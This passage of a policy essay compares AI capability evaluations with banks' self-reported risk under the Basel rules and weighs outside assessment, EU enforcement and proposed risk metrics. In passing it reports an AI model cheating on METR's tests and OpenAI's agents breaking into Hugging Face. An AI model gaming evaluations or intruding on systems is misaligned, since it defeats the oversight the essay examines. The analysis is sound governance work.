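AISI found about a sevenfold underestimate for the best models when it compared a small token budget with a large one. The bottom row would put the alarm at a level that models passed long ago. Better elicitation therefore helps a developer far more than a bigger margin, because it lets the company keep a higher alarm level without taking on more risk.

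If a company adds a margin for a twofold underestimate but its elicitation was perfect, the alarm comes 89 days earlier than necessary, assuming the faster doubling time. During those days, the company pays for safeguards or delays its release. Nobody knows *k* in advance, and for a model that will stay in use for a year, *k* should also account for the better scaffolds that people will build in that time.

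### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and match the elicitation that people seeking to misuse the model could realistically achieve. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

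Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, several times as long as Apollo and AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is much vaguer about access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose defining best practice as black-box access with minimal information, the state of the art as grey-box access with substantial information, and the innovative option as white-box access with comprehensive information. This is their own reading, and a company could defend a narrower one.

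Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, which may include access to source code. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million for each violation of a company's own published policy.

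The biggest change is that the Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. A developer that reports one task out of ten now has to consider that a regulator might rerun the test. But unless the Commission has people who can build good scaffolds and hard hacking tests, its retest will also underestimate the model's capabilities. It is less clear how far its powers extend to models that a company uses only internally.

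### Objections to outside assessment

The most common complaint is that assessors depend on the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it model access and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. METR could not have tested an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model without the company's consent, and a company that disliked a report could refuse to work with METR again.

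Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on assessors, but a company can still withdraw their access after a bad review. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that they disclose any redactions and limits on access. These measures would help once an assessor is inside. A legal right of access, like the Commission's, would do more because a company couldn't revoke it.

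Employees depend on the company too. Zvi notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and argues that this may discourage others from talking to assessors. That worry seems reasonable whether or not the dismissals were justified, and a list of approved contacts won't ease it.

Companies object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Even the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers can help a rival work out the model's size and design, and an assessor who visits several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file. METR restricts its researchers to transcripts from the models they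 are authorized to see, and METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work (METR, 2026).

Technology may eventually reduce assessors' need to trust developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses a pilot in which the nonprofit AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on secure hardware, a method meant to protect confidential material during testing. The pilot fell short of its design because some of Google's code could not be inspected and Google's own services signed the proof that the system was running as agreed. An assessor worried about a dishonest developer would want proof that does not depend on that developer.

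In the pilot, the extra computing came to under 5%, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Those costs should fall if companies adopt standard terms instead of negotiating with each assessor separately. Longer evaluations also tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release, and standard terms won't solve either problem.

There are also very few assessors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the investigation that followed supports his argument. The three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they handed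 much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that their AI agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

A small team can still deter manipulation if the company can't predict which reports it will check. Suppose assessors examine a random tenth of a company's test reports in full, including the unpublished runs. If the company has distorted five reports, the assessors have a 41% chance of examining at least one of them. If the company chooses which reports they see, that chance can fall to zero, no matter how many assessors there are.

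## What happened when banks measured their own risk

Bank regulators have relied on banks' own risk estimates for decades. Loan defaults and daily trading losses eventually show whether those estimates were too low. Economists have used these outcomes, along with comparisons between banks that lent to the same company, to test whether banks understate their risk.

### How a capital ratio works

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders tend to want less of it than is good for everyone else, because deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue shift part of the cost of failure onto others. Regulators therefore set a minimum ratio:

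capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

A bank calculates the denominator of its capital ratio by multiplying each asset by a risk weight and adding up the results. Suppose a bank has capital of 8 and has lent 200 at an average weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are 100 and its ratio is 8%. If it cuts the weights by a fifth, its risk-weighted assets fall to 80 and the ratio rises to 10%, though the loans are the same. If the minimum is 8%, the bank can now pay 1.6 of its capital to shareholders or lend 25% more.

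The first Basel Accord, an international agreement reached in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Regulators set the risk weights, and an ordinary company loan got 100%, whether the company was solid or close to collapse. Banks could therefore move into riskier loans that paid more interest without needing more capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, tried to fix this by letting large banks estimate risk with their own models, once a supervisor had approved them. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A lower probability means a lower weight and therefore a lower capital requirement, so banks benefit from making low estimates.

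### Two estimates for the same borrower

The German rollout gave researchers an unusually good comparison because supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. Meanwhile, the same bank could have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others that still had fixed weights, and it had to report default probabilities for both.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan records from 2008 to 2012 for 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted internal models. For companies that had borrowed from two of those 45, they compared the banks' estimates of the company's chance of default when only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. For the same company in the same year, that bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower than the other's.

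For a typical loan, that is like reporting a default probability of 0.38% when the right figure is 0.49% to 0.54%. The bank then needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending instead of €5.85 to €6.09.

The loans with the lower estimates were not safer. Between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the loans under fixed weights. Yet their average risk weight was 49%, while the same formula would have given the loans under fixed weights an average of 59%.

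The shortfall was largest where a low estimate saves the most capital. The formula is steep for safe borrowers and flatter for risky ones, so taking a tenth of a percentage point off a very low probability reduces the requirement far more than taking it off a high one. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups:

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate ÷ reported | Capital needed per €100, using reported figures | Using actual defaults |
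|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

In the top row, the banks' estimates matched a Moody's rating of Aa3, which is very safe. The loans actually defaulted at a rate that matched Ba1, which is seven notches lower and below investment grade. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

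The €34.7 billion total is only a rough guide to manipulation. The top row accounts for €24.4 billion of it, and sorting loans by the reported number exaggerates the problem there, since even a noisy model that nobody has manipulated will put some borrowers in that row by mistake. Comparing two banks that lend to the same company avoids this problem and gives a much smaller effect.

### Honest error or strategy

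Few of these banks seem to have lowered their risk estimates just because a model was approved. A loan's estimated risk did not change significantly when it moved from fixed weights to the bank's own model. The problem was in new lending. Banks underestimated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before.

The winner's curse could produce low risk estimates without any cheating. If several banks estimate a company's risk and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank wins the loan, so the recorded estimates tend to be too low. But banks charged higher interest on the loans with lower estimates, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, and the difference also appeared among loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that the banks' lending staff knew about risks that did not reach the supervisor,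 although the interest data cover only a small part of the sample.

Another possibility is that approved models were too rigid. Loan officers could change interest rates freely, but supervisors might ask questions if they often overrode a model's estimate. Behn and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the rules. The mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse where banks had more discretion, which counts against this explanation. For default probabilities alone, however, the bias was larger under the stricter version in three of the five years. Banks with more discretion may have preferred to bias other inputs that are harder to check.

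Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and that seems right. A bank can leave out an unfavorable opinion of a company's management, for example, without writing down anything false. The evidence that banks acted strategically is that their risk estimates were lowest where they gained most from low estimates, including at banks with little capital to spare.

American data show the same link with capital. When several banks share one large loan, each reports its own risk estimate to regulators. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 14,870 loans and 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. The lowest bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loan, and the highest bank's averaged 69% above it. For a loan with a median estimate of 1%, that would mean estimates of 0.75% and 1.69%.

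Banks with lower capital ratios reported less risk. A Tier 1 ratio (core capital over risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with default estimates 0.07 points lower. Across whole portfolios, the default estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by up to 33%.

Some banks may be bolder than others, and so both hold less capital and see less risk. Plosser and Santos accounted for this by following each bank over time, and a bank's risk estimates still fell when its own capital ratio did. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, where outsiders have less information to challenge an estimate. But Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates with one another and not with actual defaults, so their results don't show which banks were right. Some of the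 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not determine how much capital they had to hold.

A Federal Reserve analysis of nine banks found less of a pattern. Their default estimates for shared loans differed substantially, but only a few banks consistently estimated higher or lower than most. Disagreement between banks' models is therefore weak evidence of manipulation unless the differences match the banks' incentives.

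The incentive argument is also a bit too flexible, because it can explain opposite results. Behn and colleagues found the worst underestimates among safe borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that the link with capital was stronger for risky borrowers, and explained that a bank needs a bigger change there to save the same amount. Tests that could have contradicted the argument are more convincing, such as whether estimates fell as a bank's capital ran short.

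*The manipulation of basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) compares 115 banks in 21 countries before and after supervisors approved their risk models. After approval, risk-weighted assets fell as a share of total assets, even after allowing for changes in the kinds of assets the banks held. The fall was sharpest among weakly capitalized banks. The study covers far more countries than the loan studies, but it is weaker evidence about motive. A bank's average risk weight can fall because the bank has switched to safer borrowers, the new model is more accurate, the model is bad, or the bank is gaming the rules, and a comparison of totals can't fully separate these causes.

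### Checking forecasts against trading losses

A supervisor may wait years to learn whether a default estimate was accurate, but can check estimates of trading risk sooner because a bank makes or loses money on trades every day. Banks report value-at-risk, which at the 99% level is the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it about 2.5 times over 250 trading days, or about a year. Each day this happens is called an exception, and counting exceptions is called backtesting.

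The capital requirement is the bank's ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions in the past year. The last two columns below are calculations that assume independent, normally distributed daily results.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the estimate is accurate | Chance if it is a fifth too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 10% |
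| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | 11% | 63% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Under 0.1% | 26% |

The test is good at catching a bank that understates its risk all year, but much worse at catching one that does so briefly. A bank that understates its risk by a fifth for one difficult quarter and reports accurately for the other three has about a two-in-three chance of staying in the green zone.

The penalty is also capped at a multiplier of 4. A bank that reports three quarters of its true risk and is given the maximum multiplier must hold capital of 0.75 × 4 = 3 times its true value-at-risk, the same as an honest bank in the green zone. If it reports even less, it needs less capital than the honest bank. The supervisor's power to ban its model and impose a harsher standard calculation should deter it from underreporting.

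The penalty also arrives late, which matters most to a bank that is short of capital now and hopes to have more next year. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether such banks report less risk, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The paper estimates that such a bank was understating its value-at-risk by about 20%.

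Exceptions are a useful measure because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value-at-risk, so its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. Begley and colleagues also controlled for each bank's usual number of exceptions and for anything that affected all the banks in the same quarter. One serious alternative explanation remains, which is that the banks that lost the most capital in the financial crisis may also have had the models that performed worst during it.

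Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between green and yellow. Crossing into yellow brings extra scrutiny, so a green bank has a stronger reason to be careful than a bank already headed for yellow. The banks headed for yellow averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for the green banks. The difference is large, but the result on equity is better evidence, because only 24 quarterly reports fell in the yellow group and a bank with several recent exceptions may simply have a worse model.

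The backtests showed no sign of the crisis beforehand. From 2002 to 2006, the banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, when accurate estimates would have produced 0.63, so their estimates looked too cautious. From 2007 to 2009, the average rose to 1.52. Backtesting compares a model with recent markets, so a supervisor can learn very little from several calm years about how the model will do in a bad one.

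### Ratios and ratings that changed too late

Capital ratios had a similar problem before 2008, even when banks reported honestly. Regulators had given some mortgage securities low risk weights, so a bank could follow the rules and still look safer than it was.

Two hypothetical banks each have capital of 4. The first has assets of 100 with an average risk weight of 50%, so its risk-weighted capital ratio is 4/50, or 8%. The second has assets of 200 with an average risk weight of 20%, so its ratio is 4/40, or 10%. If all the assets lose 2% of their value, the first bank loses half its capital and the second loses all of it, even though the second had the higher ratio. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without weights, is 4% for the first bank and 2% for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

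In the speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared how well different measures predicted which banks would get into trouble. Their sample was 100 of the world's most active banks at the end of 2006, of which 37 later needed public aid (Rogers, *Fewer and simple regulatory ratios floated by BoE's Haldane*). Simple measures without risk weights predicted trouble better than the risk-weighted ratios did. Measures based on the market value of a bank's shares did better than those based on its accounts.

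Investors can mark down a bank's shares in a day, but its accounts change only when it admits a loss. German banks still hadn't fully accounted for their losses in 2013, when a review by the European Central Bank made 25 of them set aside about €3 billion more for bad company loans.

One crisis is weak evidence for a general rule, though. Another version of the study of risk weights, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2020), found that for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, while the plain leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high. The leverage ratio did well in 2006 partly because few regulators were using it as a binding limit. A bank that has to meet only a leverage ratio can take on many risky assets, much as banks did under Basel I.

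Credit ratings were late as well. The big agencies rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Lehman Brothers still had investment-grade ratings when it filed in September 2008. Agencies deliberately move slowly because they try not to change a rating and then reverse it. The companies they rate also pay most of their fees, so, as with the banks' own estimates, an observer can't tell from a late downgrade whether caution or self-interest caused it. Under Basel II, banks without approved models could use these ratings to set risk weights, so a late downgrade could also delay a change in their capital ratios.

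### A floor under the banks' own figures

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors behind the accords, kept internal models but limited how far they could lower a bank's capital requirement. It set the limit partly because banks' figures varied so widely. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* reports that average risk weights ran from 25% to 61% for loans to large companies, and from 5.2% to 80.2% for mortgages. Banks that modelled their risk honestly would get somewhat different figures, but hardly ones this far apart.

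Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard weights. The total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard figure. If its models give 60 and the standard weights give 100, it has to use 72.5. With capital of 8, its capital ratio drops from 13.3% to 11.0%.

The floor's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is biased, or why. The German and American researchers had to work hard to rule out innocent explanations, using data that most outsiders never see. But the floor only limits the size of an understatement. A bank whose honest figure is 90 can still report 75 and stay above the floor.

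The floor might have missed much of the German problem. The average weight was 49% on loans under banks' own models and 61.6% on loans with standard weights. The first figure is about 80% of the second, so if the two groups of loans were otherwise similar, the average modelled weight was above the 72.5% floor. This is only a rough check, because the standard weights have changed since and individual banks could have been far below the average.

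The main objection to a floor is that it makes capital less sensitive to real differences in risk. Suppose two banks each have a standard figure of 100, and accurate models would give 40 for the first and 70 for the second. Under the floor, both must use 72.5. The first bank needs as much capital as the second despite its safer loans, and it could replace them with riskier ones until its own figure reached 72.5 without needing more capital. This is a milder form of the problem that led regulators to abandon the flat weights of Basel I. It affects low-risk lenders most, even if they measure their risk honestly.

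The floor affects more banks as regulators phase it in. The *Risk.net* article *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* cites Basel Committee figures that put the share at 6% at the end of 2021 and almost a quarter by 2028.

The European Union has applied most of the new rules since January 1, 2025, but the floor's phase-in ends in 2032, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. Some in Europe want to weaken the floor before then. The think tank CEPS (2026) argues against this, saying that the extra capital is small for the sector as a whole and that there is no evidence of capital requirements holding back lending in the euro area. The German study makes the claim about lending less certain, because banks that moved to internal models, and so needed less capital, increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Raising requirements could therefore reduce lending, though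 not necessarily by as much.

Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply them from January 1, 2027, two years later than it first planned. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) notes that banks may keep their existing market-risk models for another year, so that Britain can align with the United States if it chooses. Australia, Canada, China and Japan have also made progress on the new standards, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*.

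In March 2026, American regulators proposed a plan without a general 72.5% floor, but CEPS warns against treating it as a precedent for dropping Europe's. The American plan would remove most internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from failures such as fraud or computer breakdowns) and keep them mainly for trading. A floor is unnecessary where banks can no longer use their own estimates to set their capital.

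## Which lessons from banking apply to AI

AI developers, like banks, measure the risks of their own business and save money when the measured risk is low. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting six mechanisms from Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, because the strongest models appear there first and few laws apply to them.

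| Basel III mechanism | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital that rises with the risk of a bank's assets | Testing, audits and restrictions that rise with a model's risk |
| Stricter rules for the largest and most connected banks | Stricter rules for developers whose failure would do the most damage |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly across the industry |
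| Standard public disclosures | Published figures on computing use, safety tests and incidents |
| "Living wills", or plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical experts inside central banks | A government unit able to check developers' claims |

Britain, the United States and the European Union already have government units with the expertise to assess AI models. But nobody yet tightens controls when the whole industry speeds up.

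### Three measures of a model's risk

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

*C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry.

Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) count the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its flaws:

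CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α)

For each group of testers, *h* is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence and α is a weight for access. α is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to train it further, 0.4 for an interface with raised usage limits, and 0.2 for an ordinary interface. Mehta calls these weights placeholders.

The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1. A model scores higher the more consistently it refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint, both under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Unlike a capability evaluation, the score measures what a model tends to do.

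Mehta's appendix works through an invented Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside one company. Its training compute is 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimate of ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta uses the upper ends of the ranges instead, so that a developer pays for keeping secrets:

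3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

That puts Model X in the top risk tier, which in this example starts at 5 × 10^25. Models in that tier need 1,000 weighted red-team hours, and Model X has 588.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

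Its robustness score of 0.62 also falls short of the required 0.75. The developer therefore has to cut the model off from most of the network and stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an outside audit. The developer also can't add users or tools, and has to let independent evaluators test the model.

Penalizing secrecy is a good idea, but it is less straightforward than Mehta suggests. He attributes Model X's place in the top tier to the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools. Even if the developer disclosed everything about the tools and fixed autonomy at 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10^25, because the reach is also uncertain.

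The red-team rule also has a gap. Without any more testing by outsiders, the developer could make up the missing 412 hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, which would take ten people less than four weeks. A separate minimum for independent hours would close this gap. So would better access, since a government institute with full access could make up the missing hours by working 364 more hours.

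A more basic limit of ECAR is that two models with the same compute, autonomy and reach get the same score even if only one can break into a bank. This makes ECAR harder to lower through weak elicitation, but it also means ECAR can't be used to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. And because autonomy is measured relative to the industry's leader, an unchanged model's score can fall when a rival releases something more autonomous. If the leader's autonomy doubled, Model X's upper estimate would drop to 3.2 × 10^25, out of the top tier.

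### Mehta's answer to gaming

Mehta regards gaming of the measures as his plan's most important structural weakness and takes three remedies from banking. Any trained evaluator would use standard tables to score autonomy and reach. Developers would publish their own ECAR beside the standard one, so readers could see any difference. Outside auditors could check the scores, and developers would face penalties for serious misreporting. Mehta models the tables on the output floor, though he mistakenly describes the floor as a cap on banks' own figures.

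Tables should work well for facts that an auditor can list, such as which tools a model has and which systems it can write to. They won't help much with skill, because inspecting a model's permissions doesn't show how capable it is. Auditors need a standard test for that instead.

### What carries over

The closest match between banking and AI is that interested parties measure themselves. The output floor limits how much banks can understate their risk, and it does so without anyone having to prove a motive. This is just as valuable for AI, where outsiders can rarely prove one.

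Fixed thresholds also give companies in both industries a reason to stay just below them. Anthropic's reported figure of 1.97 against a threshold of two shows how much can depend on a tiny difference, though it doesn't prove that anyone aimed for it. Mehta prefers thresholds that move with the industry, because developers would find it harder to time their releases around them. Moving thresholds suit rules about how much testing a developer must do, but not limits on weapons knowledge, which is no less dangerous once every leading model has it.

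A standard measure is useful alongside a company's internal one, even if it is cruder. Suppose evaluators run three companies' models in the same simple scaffold, and each company also reports its own best result. Two companies report time horizons about twice as long as the evaluators measured, and the third reports one slightly shorter. The third company has either found nothing that helps its model or not tried very hard, so a regulator would have reason to question it first.

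Penalties also carry over from banking, as does the lesson that a capped penalty may be too small. A fine deters misreporting only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. Suppose a misleading result lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, and auditors catch one such result in ten. The fine then has to exceed $500 million. At the same detection rate, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter misreporting only when the gain is below $100,000. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be enough for a company with turnover above about $17 billion.

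### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, so a bank that hides a loss has to falsify something else too. Auditors can also rely on common rules. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognizes the accounting standards of an independent nonprofit board. AI has no accounting identity to audit, as Mehta concedes, so a low hacking score doesn't have to balance against any other number.

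This difference matters less than it first seems, because no identity constrained the German banks' default estimates either. The errors in those estimates became clear only when borrowers defaulted.

Checking risk estimates against outcomes is much harder for AI than for banking. A bank's trading desk produces about 250 daily results a year, but nobody wants to wait for even one AI catastrophe to test an estimate. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and the true figure is 5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90% at the developer's figure and 60% at the true one, so ten such years would provide very little evidence about which figure was right.

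Regulators could backtest developers' claims about what their models can do. For each of 20 skills, a developer might state a level that it is 95% confident nobody will exceed with its model in the next six months. If that confidence is justified and the errors are independent, outsiders should exceed about one of the 20 levels, and four or more less than 2% of the time. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, since one clever scaffold could push a model past several levels at once. The method also works only for models that outsiders can use. But it would give developers a record of accuracy, which they don't have now.

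*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends reverse stress testing for harms with no precedent. Supervisors start from a failure of the whole financial system and work back to the attack most likely to cause it. AI evaluators could start from a successful attack on a power grid, list the skills it would take, and test models for the rarest of them. They would still miss any attack they hadn't imagined.

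Investors also reprice bank shares every day, and before 2008 share prices gave better warning than banks' accounts did. Mehta writes that AI has no such signal. That may soon change, because Anthropic plans to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. But a share price reflects expected profit, and a frightening new ability might raise it. Shareholders can also lose only what they invested, however much the company harms others.

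*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a different way to put developers' money at stake, in which they would join a mutual insurer that enforces standards and reviews incidents. Each member would then have a reason to care whether the others tested honestly. Any such scheme is limited, according to the article in Common Dreams, because insurance and capital requirements assume that a company can pay for the harm afterwards.

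When buffers fail in banking, a central bank can lend freely to stop a panic. Mehta finds no equivalent for a misaligned AI system that has begun to spread. Developers can still switch off models that run on their own computers. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, report that Anthropic temporarily disabled two models after the US government imposed export controls. But switching a model off doesn't undo an attack, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out.

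AI also changes much faster than banking. German supervisors took up to five years to approve banks' models. At METR's estimate of the recent rate, the time horizon would double about 20 times in that period, and even quarterly reports would be a full doubling apart.

Banks gain from low estimates of risk, so supervisors know to guard against underestimates. AI developers have incentives to report both high and low capability scores, so a rule that guards only against low scores will miss inflated ones. Publishing the developer's score beside a standard one helps in both cases, because readers can see a gap whichever score is higher.

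### An output floor for capability tests

The following translation of the output floor is an illustration and not part of Mehta's plan. Under the Basel rule, a bank uses its own total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher. For a capability threshold, the matching rule would be

ability used for the decision = the higher of the developer's result and the outside result

The discount does not carry over to AI test results. Regulators leave banks some room to disagree with a risk weight because it is an estimate that may be too high or too low. A genuine test result is instead a lower bound on a model's capability, so the higher of two results is more informative.

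Suppose the threshold is five hacking tasks out of ten. The developer of M reports one and outside assessors get eight, so the decision is based on the higher score, eight. The same would be true if the developer had found eight and the assessors three. The model may still be able to do more than the higher score shows, so a regulator should add a safety margin. If the developer measures a time horizon of 4 hours, the assessors measure 6, and the regulator allows for a remaining twofold underestimate, the working figure is 12 hours.

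The rule fails when a success isn't genuine. Suppose the solutions to four of the ten tasks leaked into M's training data, and M can do only one of the others. It scores five and reaches the threshold only because it memorized four solutions. Cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, has the same effect. Assessors should therefore read the transcripts of the successes and repeat the test on fresh tasks. The developer can tighten its controls in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra.

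Random error causes a milder version of this problem. The highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, as when a developer publishes its best variant's score, so each added assessor makes a false alarm more likely.

A developer's own result can only raise the final figure, so the developer may be tempted to leave the hard elicitation to the assessors. A penalty for developers whose results repeatedly fall far below those of outside assessors would reduce that temptation. When a company advertises an ability to customers, however, the lower result is the safer one to believe.

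### Averages, triggers and lag

Mehta would base each model's ordinary restrictions on trailing measures, which cover weeks to a few quarters instead of a single day. For the industry as a whole, he proposes a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the leading developers' combined ECAR has been rising. Officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how far to tighten the rules.

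Trailing measures make it less useful to arrange one good result on the measurement date, but they also lag behind current capabilities. The table below covers a hypothetical case in which a developer tests monthly, its models' time horizon doubles every 89 days, and the regulator takes the geometric mean of the latest results.

| Monthly results averaged | Reported share of true horizon if all results are honest | If the developer halves the newest result |
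|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 79% | 63% |
| 6 | 56% | 50% |
| 12 | 28% | 26% |

Averaging three results considerably reduces the benefit of doctoring a single test, but it also makes every honest developer appear 21% less capable than it is. Averaging six makes honest developers look almost as weak as a cheating developer would have looked under a single test. If a developer halves *every* result, averaging doesn't help.

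Mehta replies that a trailing average need not be slow. He ties the averaging period to how fast AI capabilities double. He also adds triggers that tighten the controls without waiting for the average if a model crosses a pre-announced threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities.

The trigger deals with sudden jumps, provided somebody detects them. But it is a fixed threshold, so a developer can avoid it through weak elicitation, and averaging doesn't prevent this. The sensible approach is to tighten controls after a single credible result and use the trailing measure only to decide when to relax them. If that measure is late, the developer stays under restrictions for some extra weeks, but the public is not harmed.

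### The charge of false assurance

Mehta himself raises the most serious objection to his plan, which is that it could copy the ratios, tiers and buffers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and so make people feel safer than they are. His measures are estimates built on other estimates, and AI may change too quickly for the kind of judgment that bank supervisors exercise. The American agencies he has in mind, an export-control bureau and the testing center CAISI, have no power to demand reports, and current policy gives them little reason to seek that power.

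He answers that he is borrowing what the Basel tools do, not their exact form. The measures are a starting point for pilot exercises, which would calibrate them and could prove them wrong. In these exercises, participants would act out events such as an insider stealing a model, and observers would record how quickly people noticed and responded.

This is a fair defense of running a pilot, but the exercises couldn't do everything Mehta wants. Response times can show whether the reporting system works, but not whether a model with an ECAR of 6 × 10^25 is more dangerous than one with half that. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the scores with real incidents or with the results of good capability tests.

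Until someone does, the numbers will look more exact than they are. The low ends of Mehta's ranges give Model X an ECAR of about 1.7 × 10^25, just over a quarter of the upper figure, and the boundary of the top tier lies between the two. A regulator could limit the damage by adding restrictions when a score is high but never treating a low score as permission.

### Licensing and supervision

In drug regulation, by contrast, companies must run tests and the regulator can refuse to let them sell the product. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that make this work and finds that frontier AI does not yet meet them. A drug is a fixed molecule, while anyone with access to a model may alter its abilities with further training or a new scaffold. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have large samples in which to measure it. An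 unapproved drug is harmless on the shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model and use it.

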